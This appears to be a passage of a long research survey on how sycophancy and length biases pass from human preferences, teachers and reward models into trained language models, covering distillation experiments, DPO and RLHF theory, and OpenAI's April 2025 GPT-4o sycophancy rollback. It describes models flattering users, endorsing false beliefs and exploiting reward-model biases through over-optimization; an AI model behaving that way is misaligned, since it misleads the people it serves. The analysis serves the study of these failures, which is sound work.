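Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, examined which of a teacher's answers a student picks up. They trained 4,189 models on images, sound and text. In the main experiments, the student had the teacher's architecture and starting weights, so it could in principle have copied the teacher perfectly. They used two controls to measure how much a network agrees with the teacher without learning from it. One was the same network trained independently, with the data in a different order. The other was distilled using a uniform target, which gives every class the same probability, instead of the teacher's output.

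Mason-Williams and colleagues measure agreement with the teacher separately on the questions it gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose a teacher answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The better control gives the same answer on 540 of those 600 (90 percent) and makes the same mistake on 220 of the other 400 (55 percent). A distilled student matches the teacher on 552 (92 percent) and 260 (65 percent). Agreement is 2 points higher where the teacher is right and 10 points higher where it is wrong, a pattern the researchers call negative asymmetric transfer. The starting figures are invented, but the increases match the largest they found in Nano-GPT, a small language model trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare.

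Part of the asymmetry may reflect how much room the student has to agree more with the teacher. The control in the example already shares 90 percent of the teacher's right answers, which leaves 10 points to gain, compared with 45 points on the wrong answers. The student closes about a fifth of the gap in both cases. The 40 additional shared mistakes are not necessarily additional mistakes, because the control may have got those questions wrong in a different way. Nano-GPT students that relied mostly on the teacher were slightly more accurate than independent ones, at 58.1 percent against 57.4 percent. But a model whose errors line up with its teacher's has the teacher's bias, even if it makes fewer errors in total.

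The amount of transfer depended on how soft the teacher's labels were. One teacher, trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, had fitted its training images so closely that its probabilities for them were almost hard labels. Its students shared only 0.2 points more of its mistakes than the controls did. When the researchers trained the teacher on randomly distorted images, its test accuracy rose from 61 to 64 percent, but it became less certain about the training images, so its labels contained more information. The increase in shared mistakes then reached about 12 points, far more than the increase in shared right answers.

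The effect was clearest when the researchers planted an error by training a Nano-GPT teacher on text in which "tha" replaced every "the". On test prompts that ended in "th", the teacher produced "tha" 454 times and "the" 285 times, while independent models averaged 106 "tha" and 665 "the". Students that gave the teacher 90 percent of the weight in training averaged 436 and 344, close to the teacher's figures. At a weight of 10 percent, students produced "tha" no more often than the independent models did.

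The loss explains why the weight matters so much. With weight α on the teacher, it pulls the student's probability for each class toward

target = (1 − α) × correct label + α × teacher's probability

where the correct label is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. If the teacher gives a wrong class 30 percent, the target for that class is 27 percent at α = 0.9 and 3 percent at α = 0.1. The same pull applies to right answers, but the correct label already supplies most of the push there, so the teacher adds less.

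Larger students agreed with the teacher more, especially on its mistakes. When the researchers widened the student from a tenth of the teacher's width to the full width, the increase in shared right answers grew by a factor of 2.4, and the increase in shared mistakes by a factor of more than five. Raising the temperature did not reduce shared mistakes without also reducing shared right answers. In a smaller student, going from T = 1 to T = 4 cut the increase in shared mistakes from 6.3 to 2.2 points and the increase in shared right answers from 1.9 to 0.1.

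### Gains that need no teacher

Mason-Williams and colleagues' second control raises an objection to both the first and second views. If a uniform target helps as much as a real teacher, the student may not be learning much from the teacher. The table gives test accuracy in percent at the best of three weights, for the first teacher in each setting.

| Task | Independent model | Uniform target | Real teacher |
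|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 95.2 | 95.7 | 95.4 |
| Small ImageNet, teacher trained on distorted images | 64.0 | 65.7 | 64.4 |
| Spoken commands | 87.0 | 89.2 | 88.7 |
| Shakespeare, Nano-GPT | 57.4 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| ImageNet, smaller student | 68.0 | 68.4 | 70.3 |

A uniform target contains no knowledge about the example, so its benefit must come from regularization, which here means discouraging overconfident predictions in general. In the first three rows it did better than the teacher, so developers in that position could get the gain without the teacher's mistakes. The objection also limits the second view, because some students hardly came to resemble their teachers, in their mistakes or otherwise. But the real teacher was clearly better on full ImageNet and somewhat better on Shakespeare, and in both cases its students also shared more of its mistakes. When a teacher's scores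 contain useful knowledge, students seem to learn its errors too.

cDPO softens the hard labels on preference pairs by mixing in a uniform target. It performed worse than ordinary DPO in most of Cho and colleagues' comparisons, so this kind of regularization may help less in preference training than in classification.

### Soft and hard labels from the same teacher

Most of these experiments compare a teacher's soft labels with correct hard labels, so they change the label's source as well as its form. Behrens and Zdeborová came close to isolating the form by varying the temperature, since soft labels approach hard ones as the temperature falls. Their teacher was a small transformer that had memorized sums in modular arithmetic (the remainder after division by 113) without learning the rule. Students trained on its labels at a temperature of 10 reproduced its failure on new sums, even though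 they trained five times as long. At a temperature of 0.1, students with enough examples learned the rule and surpassed the teacher, so in this case the softness of the labels passed on the error.

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, found the opposite when they studied memorized text. They counted a passage as memorized if a model, given its first 50 tokens (words or parts of words), reproduced the next 50 exactly. Their teacher had 12 billion parameters and their students 1.4 billion. A soft student learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. A hard student trained on text the teacher had generated, which records only the tokens chosen. Both memorized 0.07 percent of the training passages, compared with 0.17 percent for a model of the same size trained without a teacher. The teacher had memorized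 1,955 passages that this independent model had not. The soft student reproduced 18 of them, and the hard student reproduced 50.

The student's size relative to the teacher's probably explains much of the contrast. Behrens and Zdeborová's transformer students had the same architecture as their teacher and could match it. Borkar and colleagues argue that a small student cannot match a large teacher's certainty about a difficult passage, and that soft targets let it remain uncertain, whereas hard targets push it toward the exact words. This protection is likely to be weaker for a simple bias such as a preference for longer answers, which takes very little capacity compared with reciting fifty tokens.

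### When the student is a policy

None of these experiments trained a policy on a reward model's scores. A reward model gives one number for a whole answer rather than a probability for every class or token, so each example transmits less. But Behrens and Zdeborová's linear experiment shows that single numbers are enough when there are many of them, and developers can score as many answers as their compute allows. A policy could not recover all of a large reward model's weights this way, but it would need far fewer scores to learn how much the reward model adds for length.

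A distilled classifier often has correct labels to limit how much it copies the teacher's errors, but a policy usually doesn't. A policy that learns only from a reward model's scores gives the teacher full weight, as if α were 1. In the "tha" experiment, a weight of 90 percent was already enough for the student to copy the teacher almost completely. Human choices could serve as the correct labels. Following Lukasik and colleagues, developers could check the reward model against choices it had not trained on and give its scores less weight on the types of pair where the two disagree. That would catch errors the reward model made on its own, but not biases that the annotators share.

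A student probably copies its teacher's errors more easily when the two models are similar. Ojha and colleagues found little transfer of weaknesses between a transformer and a convolutional network, and Cheng and colleagues found that students agreed most with teachers of similar size. Reward models and policies are usually both transformers and often start from the same pretrained model.

The largest change is in the effect of a copied error. A classifier doesn't control which images it receives, so a weakness that few images trigger rarely causes mistakes. A policy produces its own answers, and training on reward makes high-scoring answers more common, whether or not they deserve their scores. Ojha and colleagues needed the teacher's weights to build images that fooled it, but a policy in reinforcement learning can find answers through trial and error that the reward model overrates. β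 limits how far the policy moves toward those answers.

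## Third view: the bias starts in human choices and grows with optimization

The case for the third view starts with the strength of people's own preferences. If people pick the more agreeable of two answers 60 percent of the time, a policy can learn that preference from soft labels of 0.6 or from many individual votes. β then determines how far the policy moves toward agreeable answers.

### How much people favour agreement and length

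In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted 71.3 percent of choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. With the other features held equal, any one feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

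A 56 percent preference is only six points above even, which matters little in a single choice, but strong optimization amplifies it. The preference means odds of 1.27 to 1, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the behaviour by 11.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to each, one that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong, and one that endorsed it persuasively. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They had not stated the beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so their errors probably came from being persuaded rather than flattered.

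Agreeing with the user is often the right response, and a newer study separates appropriate agreement from inappropriate agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer went along with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched human ones on about 92 percent of test items. The researchers applied this grader to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website on answers to their own prompts. Community Alignment has annotators from five countries and is meant to capture diverse values.

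The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

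In 40 to 70 percent of pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, the more agreeable one won 59 percent of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52 percent in Community Alignment. Part of this preference is justified, because people should prefer agreement when the user is right. The unjustified part varies widely between datasets, so how much sycophancy a reward model can inherit from human feedback depends on the dataset.

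The largest margin for an invalid claim comes from Chatbot Arena, where voters wrote their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces the most sycophantic rewards, because a voter who shares the mistake in the prompt will prefer the answer that repeats it. The pattern fits their conjecture, but the datasets also differ in topics, instructions and the models that wrote the answers.

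The preference for longer answers is modest in some data and much stronger in others. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for models that judge answers, people comparing the relevance of Hindi answers chose the longer one 85.6 percent of the time. These figures reflect both taste and bias. The evidence for bias is clearer in medicine, where *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, while answers that ranked higher in preference tended to do worse on safety.

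### From a preference to a change in behaviour

How much of such a preference reaches the policy? Shapira and colleagues begin with a fixed reward r and a behaviour that a number g can measure. For sycophancy, g is 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. With β converted to its meaning here, their first theorem is

change in average g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the reference model's answers to one prompt, and Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers. The result follows from the optimal policy, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(r/β)/Z. The new average of g is the old average weighted by these factors. Since the factors average 1, subtracting the old average leaves a covariance. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(r/β) among the reference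 model's answers.

For a yes-or-no behaviour, the formula becomes

change in rate = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where p is the share of the reference model's answers that agree with the user, M₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over those answers, and M₀ is the average over the corrections. In the earlier example, where agreement wins 60 percent of comparisons and the reference model agrees 20 percent of the time, M₁ is 1.5 times M₀ at β = 1, and the formula gives a rise of 7.3 points.

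The factor p(1 − p) is small when the reference model almost always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues infer that optimization barely amplifies the bias in a model that is confident in its knowledge. That inference holds only while optimization is weak. If the reference model agrees with the user 1 percent of the time, the same reward raises the rate to 1.5 percent at β = 1, but to 37 percent at β = 0.1.

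When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies further:

change in rate ≈ p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting) / β

The difference in brackets is the mean gap. Under weak optimization, its sign alone determines whether sycophancy rises or falls. In the example, the gap is 0.41, and the approximation gives a rise of 6.5 points at β = 1, close to the exact rise of 7.3.

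Strong optimization can reduce sycophancy even when agreement scores higher on average, because exp(r/β) gives most of the weight to the very highest scores when β is small. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while corrections score 0 nine times in ten and 3 the tenth time, when they are unusually well written. Agreement then averages 1 and corrections average 0.3. If the reference model agrees 20 percent of the time, the optimized policy agrees 23 percent of the time at β = 2 but only 4 percent at β = 0.5, where the well-written corrections get most of the weight. Conversely, a few very high-scoring pieces of flattery can increase sycophancy even if corrections score better on average.

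The next step is to connect the mean gap to people's choices. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, can set the two groups' rewards apart. They summarize these comparisons in one statistic:

B = average over mixed pairs of log(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that people prefer the agreeing answer, and the logarithm converts it into the corresponding reward difference under the Bradley–Terry model. If people's choices follow Bradley–Terry and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility, each learned difference matches the one in the formula. The average difference then equals B, so agreement earns the higher average reward exactly when B is positive.

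Agreeing answers can win most comparisons even when B is negative, because B gives heavy weight to lopsided losses. Suppose nine-tenths of agreeing answers beat a correction 65 percent of the time, while the remaining tenth are so dangerous that they win only one comparison in a thousand. Agreeing answers then win 58.5 percent of all comparisons, but B is −0.13, so weak optimization makes the policy less sycophantic.

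Real preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues show that the link survives if the reward model's errors are small enough:

mean gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

ε is the average error in the predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities for those pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ. Suppose people prefer agreement 60 percent of the time on every mixed pair, so B is 0.41, and δ is 0.1. If the average error is two percentage points, the gap is guaranteed to be at least 0.18, but at four points no positive gap is guaranteed.

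Circular preferences can break the link altogether. In one constructed example, a correction usually beats an agreeing answer, the agreeing answer beats a second correction, and the second correction beats the first. B is 0.32, but the best-fitting rewards are higher on average for corrections.

This argument doesn't depend on whether the labels are soft or hard. Since DPO leads to the same policy under these ideal conditions, the sign of B predicts the direction of change for both methods. But the ideal conditions exclude finite data and flawed reward models, which, according to the other two views, cause the difference between soft and hard labels.

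### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. One user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's view and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. All three had learned from human comparisons rather than AI feedback.

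Correction had a higher average score than agreement on most prompts. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of them, a share that was similar for all three reward models. The researchers did not control for tone and length, which the two instructions may also have changed, so some of the measured preference may be for an encouraging style. At least one prompt is about the model's favourite colour, where agreeing with the user is not really a mistake.

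The second test used best-of-N selection, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. No training takes place, and a larger N means stronger optimization. The corresponding formula is

change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given one. Raising U to a high power leaves almost all the weight on the top scores. With N = 16, the selected answer comes from the top tenth 81 percent of the time. If agreeing answers make up half of that tenth, evenly mixed with corrections, best-of-16 returns an agreeing answer at least 41 percent of the time, however rare agreement is further down.

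The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the mean gap and drew the answers for selection from a different language model. Sycophancy rose with N on prompts where agreement had the higher average and fell on the others. That model was also more sycophantic after training with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm).

These results support the link from rewards to behaviour, but they do not test the link from people's choices to rewards, because nobody measured human preferences on the same prompts. They also show that amplification can occur without graded scores. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it would pick the same answers if someone doubled every score or stretched the gaps unevenly.

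The direction of the effect can also depend on the starting model. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude 2's reward model, which was trained on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. One of their measures was how often a model repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. This became less common with best-of-N selection from an earlier Claude model's answers, but more common with reinforcement learning of Claude 2. The covariance formula allows for this because it depends on both the reward and the answers the starting model gives.

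A reward that reduces sycophancy can still leave a lot of it. In another test, Sharma and colleagues sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, then selected the highest-scoring one. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75 percent of the answers chosen by the Claude 2 reward model were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 percent for a scorer that always preferred the truth.

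Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how a bias grew during training. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a model judge favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they had a language model write two scoring guides, one rewarding the value and the other rewarding its opposite. They then used the judge's scores to train a policy with 3 billion parameters. After 10 training steps, policies trained to show the value endorsed unwarranted claims 0.34 points more often than those trained to show its opposite. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

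The effect is small, and the researchers chose the values to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. But the policies in each pair differed only in the source of the scores, and the effect of that source grew with further optimization.

Their training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), also changes what a score means. It generates several answers to a prompt, then subtracts the group's average from each answer's score and divides by the spread. If half the answers agree with the user and agreement is the only thing that affects the score, agreeing answers end up at +1 and the others at −1, whether the original gap was 0.1 points or 10. In such a case, this normalization removes the size of the preference from the soft scores before the policy is trained on them.

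### Higher reward, worse answers

Strong optimization can make answers worse overall while their scores keep rising, which researchers call reward over-optimization. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each unit of real quality and half a point for each unit of extra length. Quality and length vary independently among the reference model's answers, each along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Readers don't mind small departures from the usual length, but the harm grows as 0.4 times the square of the departure. Under the optimal policy, average quality rises by 1/β and average length by 0.5/β, so

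change in reward = 1.25/β
change in real value = 1/β − 0.1/β²

At β = 1, the real value of the answers improves by 0.9. The improvement peaks at 2.5 when β is 0.2, disappears at β = 0.1, and becomes a loss of 20 at β = 0.05. The reward keeps rising as β falls. The reward model's bias toward length stays the same throughout, and only the strength of optimization changes.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) recounts that Gao and colleagues demonstrated this pattern in reinforcement learning and derived scaling laws for it. Rafailov and colleagues later found related forms of over-optimization in methods that, like DPO, train on preferences without a separate reward model. The problem therefore does not require explicit scores.

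Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, show how much of the gain from reinforcement learning can come from longer answers. On WebGPT, a dataset of human judgments of long answers to questions, PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When the researchers compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length, only 2 percent of the improvement remained. This figure is uncertain because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones, but it was still only 15 percent with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. On two other datasets, 53 and 27 percent of the improvement remained under standard training.

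They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent for the policy trained on the real reward model. Language models judged these comparisons and may also be biased toward long answers.

Tripling β, the strength of the penalty, reduced the average length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120, as the third view would predict. On the other two datasets, it changed the length by only a few tokens. These results cover only the range that Singhal and colleagues could test, because training did not converge with larger penalties.

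### Bias that the reward model adds

The third view is incomplete if reward models have biases that people lack. This is possible because many different rewards can explain the same human choices. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that more data do not solve the problem. If careful answers are usually long, a reward model can fit the choices by rewarding care, length or both. The mistake may then come from how the model generalizes, even if the choices were sound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same possibility for agreement. People may rightly prefer agreement when users are correct, and a model may learn to reward agreement in general.

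Singhal and colleagues attribute most of the length increase they observed to reward models. Their three datasets favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward model's scores on WebGPT had a correlation of 0.72 with length. When they balanced the data so that preferred answers were no longer overall than rejected ones, the correlation on WebGPT fell to −0.13, and the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, barely better than chance. The correlation also fell in a dataset labelled by upvotes, from 0.55 to −0.09, but hardly changed in a third dataset with synthetic labels. So in the first two datasets, the reward model needed an imbalance in people's choices to learn the length bias.

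A high correlation does not prove that the reward model exaggerated this imbalance. Suppose people choose the longer answer 55 percent of the time and the model can detect only the answers' length. The correct scores then depend on length alone and correlate with it almost perfectly, even though the scores of two answers differ by only 0.2 points. The WebGPT reward model had an accuracy of 61.5 percent, so it may have detected little besides length.

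To compare people and reward models directly, both must judge the same pairs of answers, with one feature changed at a time. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. They then scored the same pairs with four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preference data.

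On average over the five features, the presence of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the reward models'. The averages hide large differences:

- **List formatting:** the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of pairs. In the training data, people had chosen the answer with a list 65.5 percent of the time when only one answer had one. This bias looks inherited.
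- **Jargon and vagueness:** the models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs and favoured both features far more than people did. In the training data, answers with jargon had won 54.4 percent of the time. Jargon may often accompany real expertise, and the models seem to have credited the jargon itself.
- **Sycophancy:** the reward models chose the agreeable answer about as often as people did, or slightly less. They still disagreed with the majority on 41 percent of pairs, close to the 50 percent expected from two judges who each pick at random. The models matched people's overall rate without knowing which agreeable answers people liked.

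Some of the added bias may come from how Bharadwaj and colleagues counted it, because they recorded only which answer scored higher. A reward model that gave every vague answer a 55 percent chance of winning would count as favouring vagueness in all pairs, while a majority of three people with the same preference would favour it in 57 percent. Counting winners cannot turn a dislike into a liking, so it does not explain why the average correlations have opposite signs. The people in the test also did not label the training data, and their tastes may differ from those of the people who did.

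Hard labels can also add bias when a model makes them. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three general language models as judges that named the better answer in each pair. These judges chose the sycophantic answer in about 75 to 85 percent of pairs, compared with about 50 percent for people. The judges' hard labels contained more of this bias than the reward models' scores did.

*PRIMEAPE* reports a similar result for length. Model judges chose longer answers more often than people did, by 4.7 percentage points on average. The difference ranged from +11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini to about −2 for two smaller models. When people called a pair a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time.

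The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the third view. People's choices are one source of bias, and the model that learns from them or replaces them is another. How much bias the model adds depends on the feature and the model, and using hard labels does not prevent the model from adding it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed model is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes behaviour beyond flattery, such as validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

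The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

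The mean-gap condition shows how a modest change in the mixture could have had such an effect. Suppose the primary signal subtracts 0.5 points from a flattering answer's score and user ratings add 0.3. The total is −0.2, so optimization makes flattery less common. If the signals stay the same but a new weighting changes these figures to −0.4 and +0.5, the total is +0.1, and the same optimization makes flattery more common.

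Human approval also helped the update reach the public. Small trials suggested that users liked the new model, and it did well on OpenAI's standard tests. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the users' response. Those users were rating answers to their own messages, the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues expect to produce the most sycophancy.

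The case is evidence that the source of a training signal matters, and that people's immediate reactions can be a worse source than a company's existing reward. It is weaker evidence about the exact cause, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had contributed in some cases.

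The episode shows almost nothing about soft and hard labels. A thumbs-up is a binary record of one person's reaction, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for new answers that nobody has rated. OpenAI did not explain how it turned the ratings into such a reward, so the bias may have come from the ratings, from a model trained to predict them, or from both. To separate these possible sources, OpenAI would have had to train one copy of the model directly on the ratings and another on scores learned from them, with equally strong optimization.

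## What rounding a score to a winner does to its bias

OpenAI's update changed the source and the form of the training signal at the same time. In theory, it is easy to hold the source fixed by taking a single reward model, turning its scores into soft, sampled or rounded labels, and calculating what a policy learns from each.

### Exact scores pass on an exact bias

Fisch and colleagues proved that, with soft scores, the policy that minimizes the squared-error distillation loss is exactly the one that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty. They assume that the reference model gives every possible answer some probability, that the scored pairs cover every combination of two answers to every prompt, and that the policy can represent any distribution.

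The reward-maximizing policy has implicit reward gaps equal to the reward model's gaps, so its loss is zero on every pair of answers. Any policy with zero loss must have the same probability ratio as this one for every pair. Since the probabilities add up to one, it must be the same policy.

Nothing in the proof depends on whether the scores are right. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token to an otherwise accurate measure of quality. The resulting policy is

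π(y) = π_quality(y) × exp(0.01 × tokens / β) / constant

where π_quality is the policy that training on quality alone would produce. An answer with 50 extra tokens gets a bonus of 0.5 points. This multiplies its odds against a shorter answer by e^0.5, or about 1.65, at β = 1, and by e^5, or about 148, at β = 0.1. In both cases the policy's implicit reward contains the same 0.01 points per token as the scores. Distillation copies the bonus exactly, and all of the amplification comes from β.

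With limited data or a penalty on large weights, the copy is no longer exact. In *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026) study students that learn only from a teacher's predictions on new inputs. Such a student can turn out better than its teacher or substantially worse. In the simplest version of their linear setting, with plenty of data and unrelated features, the penalty shrinks each of the teacher's weights:

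student's weight = teacher's weight × s / (s + λ)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty and s is the average square of the feature in the scored data. Suppose λ is 0.25 and the two answers in every pair differ in length by one unit, so s is 1. A length bonus of 0.5 then shrinks to 0.4. A real merit that is also worth 0.5, but differs between the answers by one unit in only one pair in ten, has an s of 0.1 and shrinks to 0.14. The length bias is weaker than before, but it is now nearly three times as large as the merit it used to equal.

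### Sampled winners pass on the same bias, with noise

The gradient of the DPO loss is linear in the label, and hard labels sampled with win probability p average to p. Sampled labels therefore give the same average gradient as a soft label of p, at every step and for every policy, including one too small to fit the data. If a length bonus raises p from 0.50 to 0.55, soft and sampled labels push the policy toward longer answers equally hard on average.

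Smaller shifts take more labels to distinguish from noise. When p is near one half, the share of wins among n sampled labels has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. With 400 labels, that is 0.025, so a shift of 0.05 is two standard errors. A shift of 0.01 takes about 10,000 labels to reach two standard errors, while the 0.12 shift from a full 0.5-point bonus takes only about 65.

Soft labels also vary from pair to pair, because the answers differ in quality. Suppose the difference in quality between the longer and the shorter answer is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The soft labels then have a variance of about 0.043, compared with 0.25 for sampled ones. A policy that ignores quality would need about 70 soft labels, instead of 400 sampled ones, to detect the same shift, and one that accounts for quality would need fewer.

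Sampling therefore does little to hide a bias as common as length, but it can hide a rare one. If only 100 pairs involve a feature, the standard error is 0.05, as large as the shift itself, and about one dataset in six would show the bias reversed. The noise makes the policy's bias too large in some training runs and too small, or reversed, in others, without reducing the expected bias.

### Rounding can remove a bias or enlarge it

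Rounding changes the labels' average as well as their variance. Suppose extra length again adds 0.5 points to an answer's score. The table shows the label for the longer of two answers, with and without that bonus.

| Longer answer's true quality | Soft, no bonus | Soft, with bonus | Rounded, no bonus | Rounded, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 better | 0.60 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 worse | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |
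| 1.0 worse | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

The bonus raises the longer answer's soft label by 0.11 or 0.12 in every row. It changes the rounded label only when the longer answer is 0.3 worse, where it reverses the label. The soft label of 0.55 only slightly favors the worse answer, but the rounded label marks it as the certain winner. Rounding does better when the longer answer is 1.0 worse, because the rounded label is still right while the bias lowers the shorter answer's soft label from 0.73 to 0.62.

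The overall effect therefore depends on how often the difference in quality is smaller than the bonus. The next table again assumes a bell curve centred on zero and gives the percentage of comparisons that the longer answer wins. Without the bonus, every figure would be 50.

| Standard deviation of quality differences | Soft or sampled labels | Rounded labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62 | 95 |
| 1 | 60 | 69 |
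| 3 | 56 | 57 |

Rounding hardly matters when quality varies a lot, but when the answers are nearly equal, it turns a mild preference for length into a win for the longer answer almost every time. In this example, rounding never lowers the longer answer's overall win rate, because the randomness in sampled labels pulls win rates toward 50 percent and rounding removes that randomness.

These win rates describe what a policy learns if it can detect length but not quality. A policy that can detect both may learn more from rounded labels, because the longer answer wins whenever it is less than 0.5 points worse and loses whenever it is more than 0.5 points worse. Across many pairs, that threshold reveals the exact exchange rate between length and quality, but not the scale of the scores, since doubling every score would leave all the winners the same.

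*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for tasks with many steps. Even unlimited comparisons without noise leave the scale of the reward unknown, and in some tasks they reveal only the order of the outcomes. Unlimited noisy comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model are more informative. They also reveal the size of the differences, because the weaker option wins more often when the two are close. This result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and people's mistakes may follow a different pattern.

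The missing scale affects the policy because, when no labels contradict each other, the DPO loss keeps falling as margins widen. A policy trained long enough on these rounded labels behaves as if β were much smaller. It gives quality and length the right relative weight but optimizes both too strongly.

A student can sometimes learn rounded labels from few examples, since the same pair always gets the same label. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) considers students able to copy a teacher's hard decisions perfectly. Such a student needs a number of examples proportional to log(1/δ)/ε to disagree with the teacher in at most a fraction ε of new cases, with a chance δ of failing. For 1 percent disagreement and a 5 percent chance of failure, that expression is about 300. This is a best case, because the theory gives the learning algorithm access to the teacher's inner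 workings and sets no limit on computation. A student that agrees with a reward model on 99 percent of winners has also copied most of its wrong choices between nearly equal answers.

### What each training method does with a score

Even when a reward model gives graded scores, the training method may discard their size. The table shows what happens to a length bonus of 0.5 when two answers are equally good.

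| Method | What it uses | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on score gaps | Full size | Implicit reward gap of 0.5 |
| DPO loss on soft or sampled labels | Full size, as a win probability | Gap of 0.5, with noise if sampled |
| Squared error on sampled winners | Compressed size | Gap of 0.24 on average |
| DPO loss on rounded labels | Order only | Gap grows without limit |
| Best-of-N selection | Order only | Longer answer always ranks higher |
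| GRPO, two answers per group | Order only | +1 for the longer answer, −1 for the shorter |
| GRPO, larger groups | Size relative to the group's spread | Depends on the other answers |

Identity preference optimization (IPO) fits winners with squared error. Fisch and colleagues point out that its loss is a special case of their distillation loss, in which the winner's reward is 1 and the loser's is 0. If the labels are sampled, the best-fitting gap for a single pair is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the higher-scored response wins. This is about half the true gap when the gap is small, but it never exceeds 1. A quality gap of 3 points shrinks to 0.91 and a bonus of 0.5 shrinks to 0.24, so the bonus goes from a sixth of the quality gap to more than a quarter of it.

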